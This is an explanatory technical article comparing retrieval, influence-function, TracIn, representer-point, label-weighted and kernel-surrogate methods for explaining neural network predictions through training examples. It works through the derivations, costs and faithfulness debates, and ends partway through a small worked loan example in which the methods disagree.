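# Case-based and influence-based explanations of neural network predictions

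## Explaining a prediction by its training examples

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. To build one that recognises fish, an engineer collects photographs of fish and lets a training procedure adjust the network until it labels them correctly, rather than describing features such as fins. One way to explain the network's prediction for a new input is therefore to show the training examples behind it. A doctor could see the old X-rays behind a diagnosis, and a loan applicant could see the past loans behind a refusal.

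Researchers have built three kinds of explanation on this idea. A case-based explanation retrieves the training examples most similar to the new input. An influence-based explanation ranks the training examples by how much removing each one would change the prediction. A linear-readout explanation splits the score from the network's last step into one term per training example. All three produce a list of examples, so they are easy to confuse. Most other explanation methods mark the pixels or words in the input that mattered. As Koh and Liang argued in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), those methods explain a prediction in terms of the finished model but do not explain where the model came from.

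### How examples become a score

An image classifier takes a photograph and outputs "dog" or "fish". A language model takes the beginning of a sentence, such as "The capital of France is", and outputs a next word. Both networks turn their input into numbers and pass the numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple non-linear function. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them.

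An input's representation at a layer is the vector of numbers that the layer computes for it. Explanations by example mostly use the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. Two photographs with nearly the same representation there get nearly the same result, however different their pixels are. The final step is usually a linear readout. For each possible answer, the network multiplies every number in the representation by a weight and adds up the products to get that answer's output score. The image network computes one score for "dog" and one for "fish", and the language model computes one for every word in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

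Training sets the network's parameters using examples, each consisting of an input and the right answer, called its label. For a language model, the label is the next word in a document. The network computes its output, and a loss function turns that output into a number that is large when the right answer got a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The training procedure moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next examples, many thousands of times. An example that the network already fits well has a small gradient and hardly changes the parameters, while an odd or mislabelled example can change them a lot.

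A trained network computes a prediction from its parameters and the new input alone, without using the training examples again. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the output of a network in use includes its scores or its choice, but not which training cases support or oppose that choice, or by how much. An explanation by examples has to reconstruct how the training cases are connected to the prediction, and they can be connected in more than one way.

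### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose a bank trains a network on 50,000 old loans, each labeled "repaid" or "defaulted", and the network rejects a self-employed baker's application. The baker's details and the rejection form the query, meaning the input and output to be explained.

Retrieval finds the past borrowers that the network treats as similar to the baker. It might return a café owner who had almost the same income and debts and who defaulted. A loan officer can show the baker that record, and the baker will understand why it is relevant. But the bank may have lent to four hundred people much like the café owner, in which case a network trained without that one record would still refuse the baker.

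A training record's leave-one-out effect is how much the outcome would have changed if that record had been missing from the training data. The record with the largest effect might belong to a landscape gardener who defaulted despite having a high income and no debts. The network fitted this surprising case badly, so the record affected the parameters strongly, and the data held few other prosperous self-employed borrowers to offset its effect. The gardener has little in common with the baker apart from being self-employed.

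The final score is the sum of 50,000 terms, one for each loan in the training set. The terms of some loans might add up to −3.5 and those of the others to +3.1, for a total of −0.4, and the network would refuse the baker. The largest single term could well belong to a florist who repaid, and it would count in the baker's favour. Subtracting the florist's term does not show what the network would have done without that record, because retraining without it would change the parameters and therefore many of the other terms.

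The baker example is invented, but Koh and Liang found the same divergence between influence and similarity in an image classifier trained on dogs and fish. They looked for the training images that most helped the classifier recognise a particular fish. Some were images of dogs whose representations were far from that of the fish.

Sign conventions differ between papers, which causes some confusion. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) follows the common convention, in which a positive influence means that extra weight on the example raises the loss on the query, so the example is harmful. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without the example. The terms "supporting" and "opposing" are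 less ambiguous. A supporting example raises the predicted output and an opposing one lowers it, whether or not the prediction is correct.

### Two traditions and a later arrival

Retrieval comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by looking up an old one. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes the usual cycle, which goes back to Aamodt and Plaza: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise it where it does not fit, and retain the result for next time. Explanations of a network mainly use the retrieval step.

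Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, searched for systems that use case-based reasoning to explain neural networks. From 1,102 search results they identified 34 papers describing 21 distinct systems, which they call twins. In a twin system, the network predicts, say, the price of a house, and a separate case-based module working on the same data retrieves similar houses with similar prices. Researchers first combined networks with case-based reasoning in 1989, but Keane and Kenny date the first true twins to 1999, when two groups arrived at the idea independently. In South Korea, Shin and Park measured how strongly each input feature affected the network's output and used those weights to search for neighbours. In Los Angeles, Caruana and colleagues compared patients by their representations in the hidden layer of a network that predicted deaths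 from pneumonia. Later, in Ireland, Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, used retrieved cases to support the predictions of models too opaque to inspect. By Keane and Kenny's account, the Irish researchers did not cite the Korean work, and later deep-learning researchers often overlooked both.

The idea of influence comes from statistics. A linear regression fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to a set of data points, and a single point can change the fit substantially. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed measuring how far the fitted coefficients move when one point is deleted. Cook showed that this can be calculated exactly from the original fit, without running a new regression for each point. The result depends on how badly the fit misses the point and how much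 weight the point has because of its position among the others.

The data point that a regression fits worst can differ from the one that influences the fit most, as one of Cook's examples shows. In data on American employment from 1947 to 1962, the regression's largest error, relative to the expected error, was for 1956. But deleting 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, changed the fit more than deleting any other year.

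A deep network has no exact shortcut of this kind. The substitute is the influence function, which Zhu and Cangelosi trace to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics. It gives the effect of a very small increase in one example's weight, which can be extrapolated to estimate the effect of removing the example. For decades statisticians applied such tools to small problems, such as Cook and Weisberg's 1980 study, which had 24 data points and 10 parameters. In 2017 Koh and Liang brought the method into deep learning by approximating the part of the calculation that takes the most computation, which made it practical for modern networks. The theory assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss. Deep networks generally violate that assumption, which is one reason later researchers have argued over what the estimates mean.

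Linear-readout explanations are the most recent of the three. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a network's score as a weighted sum over its training points, with "excitatory" points that raise the score and "inhibitory" points that lower it. Yan and colleagues reached a similar sum starting from case-based decision theory in economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in that theory in 1995 that people judge an action by how it turned out in past cases, with more weight on the more relevant ones. The sum takes little compute, but *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, notes that it depends only on the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions use the whole model.

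### What a "factor" can be

"The factor behind a prediction" can mean a single training example, a group of examples, or a feature that the examples share. An experiment by Koh and Liang contains all three. They used a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within thirty days, with data on about 20,000 patients and 127 features for each. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. The model trained on this data misjudged many of the children in the test set.

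Koh and Liang computed the influence of every training patient on the model's wrong prediction for one child. The four children remaining in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient on the list. The one who had not been readmitted to hospital made the error less likely, and the other three made it more likely. Each of the four is a factor as a single example, but none accounts for the mistake alone, since removing any one of the three readmitted patients would still leave two readmissions among three children. The four together explain more than any one of them does. Their shared feature explains still more, because the error carried over from the training children to the test child through the entry in each record that marks the patient as a child. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not revealed the role of this feature, as 14 other features had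 larger coefficients. Koh and Liang found it with a second calculation, which estimates how changing the features of a training example would affect the prediction. The original cause was the absence of twenty records, which cannot appear in any ranking of the records that remain.

Removing a group of examples can have a different effect than removing each one alone would suggest. If a data set holds two copies of the same record, deleting one may barely change the prediction, while deleting both changes it a lot. Influence functions also assume that the parameters change only slightly. Basu, You and Feizi observe in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) that removing a large group can change the parameters so much that the usual approximation becomes inaccurate.

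Identifying a feature from examples is harder still, because the examples come with no statement of what they have in common. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the comparison is based on colour when the model relied on shape.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Readers can misread an explanation and still be satisfied with it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with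 no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

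Case-based explanations are especially prone to this problem. If the search for neighbours uses only the raw input, it will return the same café owner for the baker whatever network the bank has trained, and the café owner will look just as convincing. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, goes further and argues that similar cases are a sound explanation only for models that decide by nearest neighbours or a similar method. One of his examples is an insurance quotation that comes with the story of Claire, a previous customer aged 38 with 18 years of driving experience, who had one accident in the following year. The story implies that the model based the quotation on customers like Claire, but most models don't look up past customers to make a prediction. Searching by the network's own representations, as Caruana's group did, partly answers the objection because the neighbours then depend on the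 model, but the network still doesn't make its predictions by looking up cases.

Dodge's argument has less force against the other two kinds of explanation. An influence score is a claim about training, and retraining without the example can in principle show it to be wrong. A linear-readout explanation is a claim about arithmetic, so we can check it by adding up its terms and comparing the total with the readout's score. However, Yan and colleagues fit a new readout to the network's representations to get their sum, and they treat as a separate question whether that readout chooses the same action as the original network.

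So "faithful" has no single meaning across the three, and researchers have not agreed on one even for simpler explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for methods that mark the important parts of an input, the standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. *Vision* (2026), a paper on AI agents, suggests checking whether the decision changes when the factors named in the explanation are changed. Jacovi and Goldberg would not expect any method to pass every such test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method might be faithful enough for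 judging the tone of film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others.

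## How retrieval, influence and linear-readout scores are computed

Every method in this section scores each of the n training examples for a given query, and the highest-scoring examples make up the explanation. The query's representation is φ, and the representation of training example i is φᵢ. Both are vectors of d numbers, and their dot product φᵢᵀφ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The gradient of the loss on the query is g, and the gradient of the loss on training example i is gᵢ. Gradients have one entry for each of the network's p parameters, so they are usually far longer than representations. The query's loss is computed with the output being explained as the correct answer, so a supporting example is one that lowers this loss.

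### Retrieval

Retrieval begins with choosing a layer of the network. The program runs every training input through the network once and stores the vector that the layer computes for it. For each query, the program computes a vector at the same layer and sorts the stored vectors by how close they are to it.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, list three common measures of closeness. Euclidean distance, ‖φᵢ − φ‖, is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, so their lengths do not matter. The dot product is the cosine multiplied by both lengths. A short identity connects distance and dot product:

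‖φᵢ − φ‖² = ‖φᵢ‖² + ‖φ‖² − 2φᵢᵀφ

The length of a training example's vector can affect the ranking, but the query's length cannot, because it is the same in every comparison. If all the stored vectors are equally long, the three measures produce the same ranking. Otherwise, a single photograph with an unusually long vector can rank first by dot product for many unrelated queries.

The vector can come from the raw input, from the last hidden layer, or from all hidden layers joined end to end. With the raw input, two photographs are close if their pixels match, regardless of what the network computes. In the last hidden layer, they are close if the network's final step receives nearly the same numbers for both. That layer may have lost details that a person would notice. For example, a network that sorts photographs into animals and vehicles doesn't have to distinguish cats from frogs, so the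 nearest neighbour of a cat may be a frog. Earlier layers usually retain more of the input. Joining all the layers keeps both kinds of information, but layers with more or larger numbers affect the comparison more.

None of these measures uses the training labels. If two past borrowers have the same representation, they get the same score for the baker's application, even if one repaid and the other defaulted. Yeh and colleagues found that in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the Euclidean distance between a training image and the query did not indicate the training image's class, whereas influence and representer scores did.

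The vectors can also come from a separate embedding model, a network trained to place inputs with similar meanings close together. This is convenient when the explained model's representations are unavailable. But the ranking then doesn't depend on the explained model, a weakness it shares with a search of the raw input.

For text, BM25 does without a neural network altogether. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use a variant in which a word that occurs in c of the C documents has the weight

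log((C − c + 0.5) / (c + 0.5) + 1)

In a collection of a million documents, a word found in ten of them has a weight of about 11.5, and a word found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. Their variant records only whether a word is present, so a document's score is the total weight of the query's words that it contains. A document that expresses the same idea in different words scores close to zero. BM25 and outside embeddings can find documents on the query's subject, but they provide no evidence about how the explained model treats them.

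### The influence function

Koh and Liang start from a network whose parameters θ minimise the average training loss, R(θ). At a minimum, the gradient of R is zero. Now give training example i a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εLᵢ(θ), where Lᵢ is the loss on that example. The minimum moves by some small amount Δ, to a point where the gradient of the new total is zero:

∇R(θ + Δ) + ε∇Lᵢ(θ + Δ) = 0

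Because Δ is small, straight-line approximations can replace both terms. The gradient of R was zero at θ, and it changes at a rate given by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, so the first term is about HΔ. The second is about εgᵢ, because ε is already small and the shift in the gradient makes only a tiny further difference. This leaves HΔ + εgᵢ ≈ 0, and solving for the shift gives

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹gᵢ

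The query's loss changes by the dot product of its gradient with the shift in the parameters, which is −εgᵀH⁻¹gᵢ. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/n. The predicted rise in the query's loss when example i disappears is therefore

gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / n

A positive value means that the example supports the prediction. This is an estimate of the leave-one-out effect that requires no retraining.

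The formula differs from similarity in two ways, which Koh and Liang show with logistic regression, a model with a single layer and two possible labels. First, the gradient gᵢ is the input multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so an example that the model fits well has little influence, however similar it is to the query. Second, the inverse Hessian adjusts for the rest of the training data. If many examples vary along some direction, changing the parameters in that direction would spoil the fit for many of them, so a single example can shift the parameters less in that direction than in one with little variation. The prosperous gardener's default had a large influence on the baker's refusal for both reasons.

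To see how much each part of the formula matters, Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the scores with parts removed. Without the training-loss factor, many examples that should have had almost no influence got high scores. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to support the classification of a test image as a 7, and every 1 appeared to oppose it, because pixel values, and therefore the dot product of two images, are never negative. The full formula showed that many of the opposing examples were 7s. They were so different from the test image, by the model's measure, that they lowered its confidence about that image.

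The query's gradient, g, multiplies every score. When a prediction is almost certain, the loss is nearly flat and g is close to zero, which can cause numerical problems. Yeh and colleagues computed influence scores for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and for more than 300 of them every training image had an influence of exactly zero. One remedy is to measure influence on the output score instead of the loss, since the derivation works for any smooth function of the parameters.

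Training rarely brings a large network to the single minimum that the derivation assumes. If many parameter settings are equally good, H may have no inverse, and if training stops early, the loss can curve downward in some directions. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters and never has downward curvature. They also add a small constant λ to each diagonal entry, a step called damping, which guarantees that an inverse exists.

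With these changes, the score approximates what Grosse and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the result of retraining from scratch. This function gives the parameters we would reach if we started from the finished network and pushed its loss on example i down, while penalising any change in its outputs on the training data and any movement of its parameters. Grosse and colleagues expect such a local calculation to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex new circuits.

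### Adding up the steps of training

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which estimates influence by following the training process. Suppose training uses one example at a time. A step on example i moves the parameters by −ηgᵢ, where η is a small step size, and lowers the query's loss by approximately ηgᵀgᵢ. A step that improves the fit to example i therefore makes the query's output more probable if the query's gradient g and the example's gradient gᵢ point in similar directions, and less probable if they point in opposite directions.

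An example's ideal score is the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that used it. Summed over the whole training set, these scores exactly equal the difference between the query's loss at the start of training and at the end. However, computing them requires knowing the query in advance and measuring its loss at every step. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, adds that real training processes examples in batches, because processing them one at a time would be far too slow. A single update then combines helpful and harmful examples, and the change in loss does not show which is which. Garima and colleagues divide the credit among the examples by taking the dot product of each example's gradient with the query's.

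Most training runs save their parameters at intervals, and the practical version of TracIn needs only these saved checkpoints. Writing θₖ for the parameters at checkpoint k and ηₖ for the step size at that stage, the score is

Σₖ ηₖ gᵢ(θₖ)ᵀg(θₖ)

The derivation assumes that, between checkpoints, training uses each example once and the step size stays constant. The exact formula is different for optimisers that rescale their steps, such as Adam, but Garima and colleagues expect the practical version to have the same form.

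Garima and colleagues tested the method's two approximations on a small digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. The first replaces the true change in loss at each step with the dot product of gradients. Across 100 test images the two had a correlation of 0.978, so little was lost. The second, which uses a few checkpoints instead of every step, matters more, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, identifies it as a possible source of error. In the digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, because gradients become tiny once the loss has levelled off. The choice of checkpoint also affects which examples rank highly. When Garima and colleagues planted wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked images by their influence on their own loss, an early checkpoint ranked more mislabelled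 deer and frogs highly and a later one ranked more mislabelled trucks highly, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

With a single checkpoint, TracIn reduces to gradient similarity, the dot product gᵀgᵢ, which is the influence function without the inverse Hessian. Misclassified training examples have large gradients, so they rank near the top for many different queries. Garima and colleagues therefore filtered them out of some of their lists. Other researchers instead divide the dot product by the gradients' lengths.

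TracIn can select examples that nobody would retrieve by eye. For a model of Californian house prices, Garima and colleagues looked up the supporting examples for houses in Palo Alto, an expensive city near San Francisco. The examples came from other parts of the Bay Area, from Sacramento and from Los Angeles, whereas an estate agent would compare a house with others nearby. One example was on Santa Catalina, an island also known for expensive housing.

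TracIn and the influence function treat duplicates differently. A record with an exact copy in the training set has a leave-one-out effect close to zero, but TracIn gives both copies a full score because training used both. Garima and colleagues count this in their method's favour. It is an advantage for finding out what the network learned from, but the leave-one-out effect is more useful for deciding whether to delete one record.

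### Approximating the Hessian in large models

The Hessian has p² entries, and computing and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is impractical for a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by computing only its products with vectors, each of which takes about as long as computing a gradient. They also compute H⁻¹g only once per query, then take its dot product with each training example's gradient.

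Koh and Liang found H⁻¹g by repeatedly multiplying by H rather than inverting it, using a recursion now known as LiSSA. It starts with r = g and repeatedly replaces r with g + (I − H)r, where I is the identity matrix. If the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds one, r approaches H⁻¹g. Each round can estimate H from a few randomly chosen training examples. For a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, they ran 5,000 rounds with one image each and averaged ten repetitions. Zhu and Cangelosi show that the error from stopping early shrinks by a constant factor each round. This factor is close to one when some directions are nearly flat, so LiSSA can take thousands of rounds. It also has to be rerun for every new query.

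EK-FAC computes a compact approximation of the curvature once and reuses it. Grosse and colleagues used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC builds on an older method, K-FAC, which treats each layer separately. In a simple layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these vary independently, which lets it replace the layer's full curvature matrix with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full matrix would have 256 trillion entries, while each of the smaller ones has 16 million.

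EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's estimate of how strong the curvature is. It keeps the directions that the two small matrices define and measures how much the gradients vary along each one. For a square layer, this takes about three times as much memory as the layer's weights. Assuming that these are the true directions of curvature, Zhu and Cangelosi argue that the remaining error depends only on how well the measured strengths match the true ones, which would make it much smaller than LiSSA's in large models. Grosse and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold in language models, where the gradients at different words of a text are related. They still found EK-FAC about as accurate as the traditional estimators and orders of magnitude faster.

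Even with a faster Hessian calculation, the method still needs the gradient of every candidate training example. Grosse and colleagues estimated that computing these gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining itself, which was millions of dollars, for every query. In some experiments they used BM25 to select 10,000 candidate sequences and computed influence only for those. This filter excludes influential texts that share few words with the query, which are some of the most interesting ones. Alternatively, they computed each training gradient once and compared it with many queries at the same time. They compressed the query gradients to fit hundreds of them into memory, which had a negligible effect on the scores.

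Random projection shortens the gradients by multiplying each one by the same random matrix, which turns millions of numbers into perhaps a thousand. Dot products between the shortened vectors equal the original ones on average, although each has some random error. Garima and colleagues reduced gradients to 1,472 numbers for a classifier trained on 1.28 million photographs. Ordinary nearest-neighbour software can search shortened vectors computed in advance, which makes TracIn a kind of retrieval that uses gradients in place of representations. Garima and colleagues also applied a similar method to the inverse Hessian of their 240,000-parameter digit classifier, but the fitting procedure sometimes failed to converge and the scores were noisy.

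Many researchers save computation by calculating influence for the last layer only, treating the rest of the network as fixed. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in language models is spread about evenly over the layers, and that the middle layers link texts by more abstract similarities, which a last-layer score can miss. Their own calculation is also incomplete, because it covers only the multilayer perceptron blocks, which contain most of the parameters, and treats the attention layers as fixed.

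### Representer points

A linear readout allows an exact calculation. Yeh and colleagues train the readout with an L2 penalty, an extra term λ‖w‖² in the loss that discourages large weights. Consider the weights w for one class. With the usual loss for classifiers, the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to that class's score is the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 if the example belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. This is the negative of the residual eᵢ. When training has converged, the total gradient is zero:

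−(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢφᵢ + 2λw = 0

Solving for w shows that the weights are themselves a sum over the training examples, (1/2λn) Σᵢ eᵢφᵢ. The query's score is the dot product of w and φ, so

score = (1/2λn) Σᵢ eᵢφᵢᵀφ

Each term is a training example's residual multiplied by its similarity to the query. An example has a large term only if the readout fits it imperfectly and its representation resembles the query's. Without the penalty, the equation would have no 2λw term and could not be solved for w. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* remarks that, because the method needs this penalty, it could count as a property of a specially built model rather than an explanation added afterwards.

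For an existing network, Yeh and colleagues freeze everything up to the last hidden layer and fit a new penalised readout. They fit it to the original network's output probabilities instead of the labels, so that it approximates the original readout. The residual for a training example then becomes the gap between the original network's prediction and the new readout's prediction. The true label affects this residual only to the extent that the original network learned it. On CIFAR-10, the new readout's probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with the original network's.

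Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found that the explanations could be unstable even when the readout closely imitated the original network. They explained the same CIFAR-10 image with four penalties between 0.00001 and 0.1. None of the top three training images for the smallest penalty appeared in the top three for any other penalty. The ranking can change because a readout with a different penalty makes different errors on the training examples, which changes the residuals. The divisor 2λn is the same for every training example, so it does not affect the order. The original network does not determine which penalty is correct.

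They also found that the explanations barely depended on the query. Four test images that the network assigned to the same class had the same three top training images, in the same order. The product eᵢφᵢ does not involve the query, and queries in one class tend to have similar representations, so the training examples with the largest products rank highest for all of them. Such a list therefore describes the class rather than the individual prediction. Sui and colleagues printed the lists for only these four images, but a plot for a classifier of horses and cars showed that the query-independent part dominated there too.

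The replacement method from Sui and colleagues uses curvature again. It moves the trained readout's weights a small step away from their optimum, then writes the original weights as the result of one correction step, in which each training example contributes −H⁻¹gᵢ/n. Here H and gᵢ are computed for the last layer only, at the shifted weights. The terms again add up to approximately the original network's score, with no penalty to choose. The four test images now had different lists, and the top three stayed the same for four step sizes between 0.0005 and 0.01. Sui and colleagues observe that the result is very similar to an influence function. The rest of each term is the same for every training example, so the method ranks examples by their last-layer influence on the output score, computed at slightly different weights.

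### Label-weighted sums

Yan and colleagues also freeze the representation and fit a linear readout, but with squared error. Their training data record a return yᵢ for each case, meaning how well an action turned out. In the loan example, yᵢ could be +1 for a borrower who repaid and −1 for one who defaulted. The readout's weights v minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − vᵀφᵢ)² + λ‖v‖²

Setting the gradient to zero gives (G + λI)v = Σᵢ yᵢφᵢ, where G = Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ is the sum of the outer products of the training representations. An outer product multiplies every entry of a vector by every other, so G is a d × d table of how strongly the features occur together. Solving for v and taking the dot product with the query's representation gives

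score = Σᵢ yᵢ · φᵢᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹φ

Each term is a label multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient depends only on the representations, so the same coefficients apply to every action. To explain why the readout scores one action higher than another, we multiply each coefficient by the difference between the two actions' returns.

When λ is zero and G has an inverse, the coefficients are the weights with the smallest sum of squares that make the weighted training representations add up exactly to the query's. Unlike the plain dot product, they stay the same when the features are stretched or mixed in any reversible linear way, because G measures how common each direction is in the training data and its inverse scales down the common ones. G has the same role as the Hessian in the influence function, and G + λI is half the Hessian of the readout's own loss.

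When a case's coefficient is negative, the case counts against its own outcome, so a borrower who repaid would lower the baker's score. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of case-based decisions, a past case's relevance cannot be negative. Yan and colleagues therefore accept the coefficients as measures of relevance only when none is negative, although the sum is exact either way. They also prove that the readout and the original network choose the same action if the readout's best score exceeds its second-best by more than twice the largest difference between the readout's scores and the network's.

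The label-weighted sum and the representer sum can describe the same readout and still divide its score differently. The equation for v can be rearranged to λv = Σᵢ eᵢφᵢ, where eᵢ is again the residual. For this one readout, both of the following are exact:

score = Σᵢ yᵢ · φᵢᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹φ = (1/λ) Σᵢ eᵢ · φᵢᵀφ

The two versions have the same total but different individual terms. Suppose the readout predicts the café owner's default almost exactly. The residual is then close to zero, so this loan has almost no weight in the residual version, but its label still has full weight in the other. An exact sum therefore doesn't determine how much each training example contributed, because that also depends on how we choose to write the weights.

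For one frozen readout, the remaining methods are closely related. The influence on the output score is the residual multiplied by φᵢᵀH⁻¹φ. Gradient similarity is the residual multiplied by φᵢᵀφ, up to a constant. Yan and colleagues point out that the representer score and the gradient score on such a readout rank the training cases identically by size, and can differ only in sign and scale.

### Kernel surrogates

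Last-layer sums treat the earlier layers as fixed, although those layers learned from the same examples. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks via Neural Tangent Kernel Surrogate Models* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes the whole network by using gradients as features. Near its trained parameters, a network's output f(x) changes almost linearly with small changes in the parameters, at rates given by the gradient ∇f(x). This gradient can serve as a very long representation of x. The similarity of two inputs is then ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ∇f(x), called the neural tangent kernel. If the gradient is taken only over the last layer's parameters, it equals φ, and the kernel is the ordinary dot product.

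The surrogate is a linear model built on these similarities. It fits a weight wᵢ to each training example and scores the query by summing the terms wᵢ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ∇f(x). These are gradients of the output, whereas TracIn uses gradients of the loss, so the labels affect the explanation only through the fitted weights. The sum is exact for the surrogate, but how well it explains the network depends on how closely the surrogate's outputs follow the network's, which must be checked separately. TRAK uses the same linear view of a network to estimate influence from a small number of checkpoints, and Zhu and Cangelosi describe it as scalable to vision and language models.

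### What each method needs and costs

Yeh and colleagues found that influence functions took an average of 267 seconds to score every CIFAR-10 training image for one query, while their representer-point method took 0.1 seconds after a single refit of about seven seconds. The difference comes mainly from the number of parameters and the iterative calculation of H⁻¹g, because inverting H takes little time when the matrix is small. On a frozen readout with 16 features and 500 training cases, Yan and colleagues measured the same time for influence scores and label-weighted terms, about 0.013 milliseconds per query.

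In the table, "gradients" means gradients of the loss, which already contain the labels and residuals, unless it says otherwise.

| Method | Score of training example i | What it uses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by representation | φᵢᵀφ, the cosine, or −‖φᵢ − φ‖ | Representations; no labels, residuals, gradients or curvature | One pass through the network per training example, then nd operations per query |
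| Retrieval by outside embedding | The same, with another model's vectors | Nothing from the explained model | One pass through the outside model per training example |
| BM25 | Total rarity weight of shared words | Words only | A word index; no network |
| Influence function | gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / n | Gradients and curvature | np² + p³ operations if exact; with EK-FAC, one curvature fit and a gradient per training example |
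| TracIn | Σₖ ηₖ gᵢ(θₖ)ᵀg(θₖ) | Gradients; no curvature | A gradient per training example at every checkpoint |
| Representer points | eᵢφᵢᵀφ / 2λn | Residuals, measured against the labels or the original network's outputs | One refit of the last layer, then nd operations per query |
| Sui and colleagues' replacement | Last-layer −H⁻¹gᵢ/n applied to φ, plus a constant | Last-layer gradients and curvature | Inverting or approximating the last layer's Hessian |
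| Label-weighted sum | yᵢφᵢᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹φ | Labels, and the curvature of the squared-error fit | nd² + d³ operations once, then d² + nd per query |
| Kernel surrogate | wᵢ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ∇f(x) | Gradients of the output; labels through the fitted weights | A gradient per training example, and about n² comparisons to fit the weights |

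## A worked example in which the methods disagree

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose a lender has made four loans and wants to predict the profit on a fifth. A network represents each borrower as two numbers, and each label is the profit on the loan in thousands of dollars. Borrower A has the representation (1, 1) and the label 2. Borrower B has the representation (1, −1) and the label 0. Borrowers C and D share the representation (0, 1), but C's label is 3 and D's is −1. The query is a new applicant with the representation (2, 1).

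The readout has two weights, v₁ and v₂, and no intercept (a constant added to every score). Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. For these four loans, the matrix G has 2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the representations multiplied by their labels add up to (2, 4). Solving Gv = (2, 4) gives v = (1, 1), so the predicted profit for the applicant is 2 + 1 = 3.

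### Three answers for one prediction

Retrieval picks A, which is at a distance of 1 from the query. C and D are at a distance of 2, and B is at about 2.24. A also ranks first by cosine similarity and by dot product.

The label-weighted sum has one coefficient per loan. Dividing the query's two numbers by 2 and 4, the diagonal entries of G, gives (1, 0.25). Each loan's coefficient is the dot product of this vector with the loan's representation, which is 1.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for both C and D. Multiplying the coefficients by the labels gives terms of 2.5, 0, 0.75 and −0.25, which add up to 3. A again has the largest term, by a wide margin.

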